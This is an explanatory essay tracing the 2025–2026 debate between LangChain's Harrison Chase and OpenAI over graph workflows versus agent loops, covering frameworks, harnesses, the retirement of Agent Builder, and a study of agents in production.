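The Latent Space newsletter reported on the day Chase's essay was published that OpenAI's guide had been less well received than Anthropic's article. It acknowledged that a "word by word teardown" could look like a declaration of war, especially from someone not usually quick to anger, but argued that Chase wasn't really picking a fight, because he left room for everything between workflows and agents. It called his argument "remarkably" balanced and stated its own position in a heading: "Workflows AND Agents, not OR".

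Latent Space endorsed Chase's general position more than his replies to OpenAI. It set aside the parts about LangGraph and highlighted his suggestion that developers can replace each model call in a workflow with an agent. It found the case for supporting both workflows and agents hard to dispute, and thought it more useful to ask how good a trade-off developers could currently get between them. It also sympathized with what it called "Team Big Model", the people who expect better models to make hand-built workflows obsolete. Latent Space knew Chase well, as he had appeared on its podcast several times.

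The few readers who commented were mostly friendly. One called LangGraph LangChain's best product so far and said that they, like most people building these systems, thought in terms of a spectrum of agency. The same reader still preferred Anthropic's explanation of agents and workflows to anyone else's, although it oversimplified the difference. None of the commenters defended OpenAI's position on graphs.

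On 25 April LlamaIndex, a competitor that makes one of the frameworks in Chase's table, published its own advice on building agents. *Bending without breaking* reported that people had widely shared the OpenAI passage on social media, and used the passage to explain the design of Workflows, LlamaIndex's orchestration system. The company had experimented with "more rigid, graph-based approaches and came away dissatisfied". In Workflows, developers write each step as an ordinary function. A step finishes by emitting an event, a small package of data that triggers whichever step is waiting for it. Developers can let a model, ordinary code or both choose what happens next.

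LlamaIndex therefore shared OpenAI's dislike of graphs and Chase's preference for mixed systems, which supports Chase's point that these are separate questions. It recommended fixed steps for well-understood processes and for costly, irreversible actions such as billing a customer, and more freedom for the model with contracts, emails and unforeseen situations. For borderline refunds, it suggested involving a person, like the clerk in the example above. Its complaint about graphs comes from experience, but it didn't describe the experiments or name the graph systems it had tried, and it was promoting an alternative.

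Hacker News shows few signs of a large debate. The tracking site Plushcap has a blank entry for the points Chase's essay received there, which may only mean that Plushcap has no data. It lists 480 points for Octomind's complaint about LangChain the year before. One submission of the Latent Space article got a single point and no comments. Its title ends in "(2025)", which Hacker News users normally add to articles from earlier years, so it was probably posted in a later year and says little about interest at the time.

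LangGraph still divided opinion. In June 2025 the Hacker News user pinter69, who had seen bad reviews of LangChain that were more than a year old, asked in *Ask HN* whether a team experienced with LLMs had any concrete reason to use LangGraph. One commenter praised it for complex systems that have to track state, and said using it was faster than building a custom pipeline. The same commenter found it hard to learn and warned that debugging several agents could be unpleasant if the state was messy. Neither user was responding to Chase's essay, but the reply matches his account of low-level frameworks.

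Chase's criticism of agent abstractions also found later support from Armin Ronacher, a programmer outside both companies. Willison (2025), in *Agent design is still hard*, reported Ronacher's conclusion that the available abstractions weren't yet worth adopting. Ronacher argued that models differ too much for one ready-made class to suit them all, and he advised developers to build their own.

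## Whether better models made workflows unnecessary, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's side could also argue that if models keep improving, a model calling tools in a loop might eventually handle any task, and nobody would need to lay out the steps. Chase addressed this argument in his April 2025 essay. He expected simple tool-calling loops to get better and to be enough for some applications. For others, he expected workflows to remain simpler, cheaper, faster and better. He thought most systems in production would combine the two, and he doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic would disagree.

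### When Chase expected a plain loop to be enough

Chase thought a plain loop would probably be enough only if somebody had trained the model on a lot of data specific to the task. A company with an unusual task could train its own model. Otherwise the task had to be common enough that the large AI labs were already training on it.

Chase's example of special training was Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for researching a question online and writing a report. It is a simple loop around a model that OpenAI trained for that job. He believed only the large labs could train a model this way at the time, and he was very interested in whether a small startup ever would.

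Chase's example of a common task was coding. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which both write software from a terminal (a text-only command window), were already simple loops, and Chase would "bet heavily" that their models had trained on a great deal of code. Even for coding, the tool a model is used in might have to closely match the one it was trained for. Chase cited a tweet by the developer Ben Hylak, who complained that the newest models were awful in the code editor Cursor and amazing outside it, because the labs were optimising them for the terminal. One tweet is weak evidence, but Chase was still working on the same problem a year later.

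He put customer support on the other side because Airbnb, Klarna and Rakuten each handle it differently, and Sierra sells a platform for building support agents instead of one agent for everybody. He would bet that most uses of agents, and certainly most in large companies, are unique in this way. The refund shop would be one example, since no lab has trained a model on its rules about broken vases. But a good enough model might be able to follow those rules from a page of instructions without being trained on them, and Chase's forecast gave little weight to that possibility.

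### The case for letting the model take over

Latent Space put the opposing case more strongly than OpenAI had. It reported that people who work closely with the big labs have seen a model update wipe out hundreds of hours of work on hand-tuned workflows. It connected this to the "bitter lesson", AI researcher Rich Sutton's observation that general methods using more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human expertise. Its examples were the Deep Research products from OpenAI and Google, followed by Bolt and Manus, which ran on Claude with very little workflow engineering. Manus does not fit easily with Chase's forecast, because it is a general-purpose agent that uses a model trained by another company.

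Latent Space also cited Hyung Won Chung, a researcher on OpenAI's reasoning models, who had noted that adding structure brings short-term gains but tends to lose out as models scale up. Latent Space acknowledged in a caption that it was using this slightly out of context. Chung was talking about the architecture inside a model, and Latent Space was applying his point to the software around it. The difference matters because a developer can delete a workflow step as soon as a new model makes it pointless, but can't remove structure from inside a finished model.

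Some workflows also outlast the models they were built for. Latent Space gave the example of AlphaCodium, a system for writing code in stages, which came out in January 2024 and was still adding value that November, after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1.

### Agent Builder and the squeeze on visual workflows

On 6 October 2025 OpenAI launched its own graph tool, Agent Builder. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) presents it as a canvas on which users drag and connect nodes. In the customer-service example, the workflow first checks a message for attempts to manipulate the model. An agent then classifies the message, and an if/else node sends it to a separate agent for returns, customer retention or general information. The financial software company Ramp reported that the canvas had cut the time it spent on each round of changes by 70%.

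Agent Builder is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's April passage. OpenAI had warned that graphs become cumbersome as workflows grow more complex, but now it offered a graph because complex workflows need "clearer visibility". It had also complained about specialised languages, yet according to its *Node reference*, users of Agent Builder write the conditions for branches and loops in one such language, Common Expression Language.

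Chase (2025) replied the next day in *Not Another Workflow Builder*. He wrote that customers had been asking LangChain for a visual workflow builder from the beginning, but that the company had left that market to others such as n8n. He objected that the average non-technical person still finds these tools hard to use, and that anything beyond a fairly low level of complexity turns into "a mess of nodes and edges".

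Chase argued that agents were a better choice than visual workflows for simple problems, and code was better for complex ones. An agent with a prompt and some tools was becoming reliable enough for simple problems, and a non-programmer could set one up more easily than a workflow. Complex problems needed branches, parallel steps and separate modules, which are easier to manage in code. That left visual builders with problems of moderate complexity, and he expected better models to shrink that range from both ends by making agents more capable and code easier to write.

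Chase's complaint about tangled graphs sounds a lot like OpenAI's in April, and neither gave an example. But Chase blamed drawing the graph and recommended writing the same kind of graph in code, which LangGraph was designed for, while OpenAI had blamed having to define a graph at all. A large graph written in code still has all its nodes and edges, so some of the mess Chase described must remain.

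Chase also had a commercial interest. By November, LangChain had its own no-code tool for building agents, which he described in *I'm Harrison Chase. Ask me anything on Nov 13 & 14th* as a small part of the business.

### Frameworks, runtimes and harnesses

In October 2025 LangChain also released a new version of its original library, rebuilt around the plain loop. Chase said on 20 October that LangGraph was popular but took longer to learn, and that many people still wanted something simpler. LangChain 1.0 therefore gives developers a ready-made agent that runs on LangGraph.

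This looks like a return to the kind of class Chase had criticised in April, when he doubted that agent abstractions were good enough for reliable agents "yet (and maybe ever)". LangChain addressed the problem with middleware, code that the developer inserts at set points in the loop, such as before each model call or around each tool call. In the earlier example, an agent refused a refund because its class had left the customer's broken vase out of a summary. With middleware, the shop's developer could replace the summarising step with one that keeps the customer's reason, although the class still hides the loop itself.

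Five days later, in *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, Chase (2025) sorted his company's three open-source packages and some of their competitors into three kinds.

| Kind | What it provides | LangChain's version | Others Chase named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Abstractions and a standard way to write an agent | LangChain | OpenAI's Agents SDK, CrewAI, Google's ADK, LlamaIndex |
| Runtime | Saved state, streaming, recovery, pauses for a person | LangGraph | Temporal, Inngest |
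| Harness | A loop that comes with default prompts, planning tools and access to files | Deep Agents | Claude Agent SDK |

Chase admitted that the lines between the categories were blurry and that LangGraph was probably both a runtime and a framework. In his April essay he had compared the Agents SDK with LangGraph and found it could do a tenth as much, but by October he placed the two in different categories. The SDK's closest counterpart in that scheme was LangChain's own agent class.

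### Chase's view of the models by early 2026

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, which the podcast app Metacast (2026) lists under 21 January 2026, Chase said that the idea behind agents had been to run a model in a loop from the start. AutoGPT, an early experiment that drew huge attention, worked that way, but it failed to deliver because neither the models nor the software around them was good enough.

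Chase thought this changed during 2025, though he couldn't say exactly when. Around June and July, LangChain noticed that Claude Code, Deep Research and Manus were all becoming popular and all used the same basic loop, so it began work on Deep Agents. Many programmers felt the change only at the end of the year, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

He credited better harnesses as well as better models, since a good model could still perform badly in a poor harness. In LangChain's own harness, the main agent received only a subagent's final message, which sometimes just referred to work above it that the main agent couldn't see. LangChain had to write better prompts to fix this.

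His most useful observation was that developers were now putting the details of a task into tools and written instructions. They used to build those details into a LangGraph graph, because the models needed the support. "There's still the same level of complexity," he said, but in natural language. In the shop, the old design might have separate nodes for gifts, damaged goods and foreign orders. The new one has a single loop and several pages explaining what to do in each case. The developer no longer has to keep edges consistent, but must make sure the pages don't contradict one another, and can't be certain the model will follow them.

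Control over context was also shifting from developers to the model. In April 2025 Chase had wanted frameworks to give developers explicit control over everything the model reads. By January 2026 he strongly believed that any agent working for long periods needed a file system, where the harness can store a long tool result and let the model look up what it needs. In another podcast early in 2026, reported by Digital Today, he described a trend towards letting the model decide what it looks at. A developer then can't know beforehand what the context will contain at, say, step 14. To find out, the developer has to read a trace, which is a record of the run made by a tool such as LangSmith.

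Chase thought agents were best used to produce a first draft for a person to check, such as a code change or a financial report. He gave the example of Klarna, where one agent answers customers first and, if it fails, a second works in the background to compile a report on the case for a human colleague. So even when Chase was most enthusiastic about the plain loop, his examples still included people and fixed handovers.

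In *On Agent Frameworks and Agent Observability*, published on 12 February, Chase (2026) divided the same history into three generations in three years: chains of prompts, then orchestrated workflows, then loops with files and memory. He wrote that a harness works now because developers can leave more decisions to the model instead of hard-coding them. He still recommended each generation for some uses, and thought a framework might be too much for a simple model request. He also named Clay, Harvey and Vanta as companies that pay for LangSmith without using LangChain's open-source frameworks. The company can therefore earn money whether or not developers build graphs, which makes his change of emphasis a little easier to trust but also gave him less reason to defend graphs.

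### OpenAI's new SDK and the end of Agent Builder

OpenAI moved in the same direction on 15 April 2026, when it added a harness to its Agents SDK with memory, file tools like those in Codex, and sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where an agent can run commands and edit documents. According to OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026), the SDK keeps a run's state outside the sandbox, so if the sandbox crashes, the SDK can start a new one and continue from the last checkpoint. A year earlier, Chase had listed this kind of recovery among the features that agent frameworks should provide but mostly didn't.

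OpenAI said in the announcement that frameworks that work with any company's model are flexible but can't make full use of the best models. It also conceded that model providers' own SDKs often don't show developers enough of the harness, which is close to what Chase had said about the Agents SDK. OpenAI offered customer testimonials but no measurements, and there was some evidence against its claim about frameworks. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark, scores combinations of model and harness, and Chase had noted in January that Claude Code, built by the maker of its models, wasn't at the top.

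According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 3 June 2026 that it would shut down Agent Builder on 30 November. It told customers to move their workflows into code with the Agents SDK, or to use Workspace Agents in ChatGPT if plain-language instructions suited them better. Chase had said that these two options were leaving less room for visual builders.

His prediction fits what happened, but it may not explain it. OpenAI gave no reason for ending Agent Builder, and on the same day it announced the end of its Evals platform and reusable prompts, neither of which is a workflow builder. Some customers still wanted Agent Builder. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer who had used it for several clients said that running the backend themselves would make the work uneconomic. Another got a replacement running on Amazon's servers but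 wrote that Agent Builder "was much easier".

By the summer the argument had moved on to who should own the harness. RDCO's *Your Harness, Your Memory* (2026), notes on an April post by Chase, records his view that harnesses are permanent and that a closed one can lock a company in by holding its agents' memory. On 28 June Chase (2026) applied this point to LangChain's products on X, matching them to the harness, sandbox and testing tools a company would need and telling readers to "own your agents!" Others were less sure that harnesses would last. Miessler (2026), in *The Answer to the Harness Question*, quotes the investor Martin Casado, who kept changing his mind about whether a harness has any value apart from the model.

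Chase was also unsure how far harnesses would converge. In a talk that Sequoia Capital published as *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness*, he advised companies to start with a general harness and customise it more the further their task is from what the labs train on. He gave legal work as an example. The task as a whole may be unfamiliar to a model, but it includes editing files, which OpenAI and Anthropic have each trained their models to do in a particular way. Deep Agents therefore swaps its file-editing tool depending on the model, which is an engineering solution to the problem in Hylak's tweet about Cursor.

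### What teams were running in production

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell models or tools. The best outside source is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by researchers at several American universities, IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners. Their main survey results cover the 86 responses about systems that were in production or on trial.

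The interviews support Chase's forecast of mixed systems. Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows, with the sequence of tasks set beforehand. One insurance system always looked up coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then checked for risks, but an agent carried out each step autonomously. Chase had recommended this blend of workflows and agents in April. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, and it did so inside a sandbox.

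The survey found that 68% of deployed agents ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran fewer than five. The researchers treat these figures as a sign of fixed workflows, but an agent that chooses its own tools can finish a refund in four steps, and a fixed pipeline can run for 40. The figures show that people stayed closely involved, while the interviews are better evidence of who chose the steps.

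Better models didn't automatically help these teams. Some had tuned their prompts and tests so closely to one model that a newer one broke the system, so they kept the old model running alongside the new one. This supports part of Latent Space's argument, because the hand-built structure made the upgrade difficult. But the teams accepted the difficulty because they valued control.

The findings on frameworks are less favorable to both companies. In the survey, 61% used a third-party framework, and LangChain and LangGraph led with 25%. Only three of the 20 interviewed teams used one. The other 17 called the models directly from their own code because they wanted to connect agents to their internal systems, found the basic loop easy to write, or worked under security rules that banned certain libraries. The researchers conclude that teams drop frameworks as their systems mature. A few teams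 had done so, but the researchers also recruited the two groups differently. The interviews began with contacts at large technology companies, while the survey went out through events, an online course and social media, where people learning to use frameworks are easy to find.

A summary accompanying the 2026 conference version of *Measuring Agents in Production* calls the best agents "deliberately simple". The study can't quite show that, because the researchers looked only at systems that had reached users and didn't compare them with similar ones that had failed. A bigger limitation is that the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and data collection ended in November 2025. By Chase's account, many programmers were just then noticing how much longer agents could work alone.

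### How the forecast held up

Chase was right that plain loops would improve. Within six months, they were good enough for LangChain to rebuild its main library around one. His condition about training data has held up only in part. He still thinks that how much a company should customise depends on how close its task is to what the labs train their models on. But he now recommends starting with a general harness even for unusual tasks. Models have become good at broad skills such as calling tools and editing files, and a company can explain much of what is specific to its work in written instructions.

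Few companies took the other route he described, which was to train a model for their own task. In the production study, 14 of the 20 interviewed teams used the labs' models unmodified, and only one used a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. OpenAI had promoted that kind of training alongside Agent Builder, with a feature for teaching models to call the right tools. In May 2026 it closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to organisations that had never used it, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 2027.

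Judging by the interviews, the forecast that most production systems would remain mixed was correct for 2025. The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Claude Mythos (2026), in *HARNESS*, a pseudonymous newsletter, reported in August that version 2.0 of Google's ADK had moved to a graph-based workflow engine, which suggests that developers still wanted workflows. Chase said in the talk on harnesses that when LangChain shows Deep Agents to financial companies, many find it "way too scary" and ask for a design with fixed steps that they can control. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but these companies also want to know in advance what the system will do.
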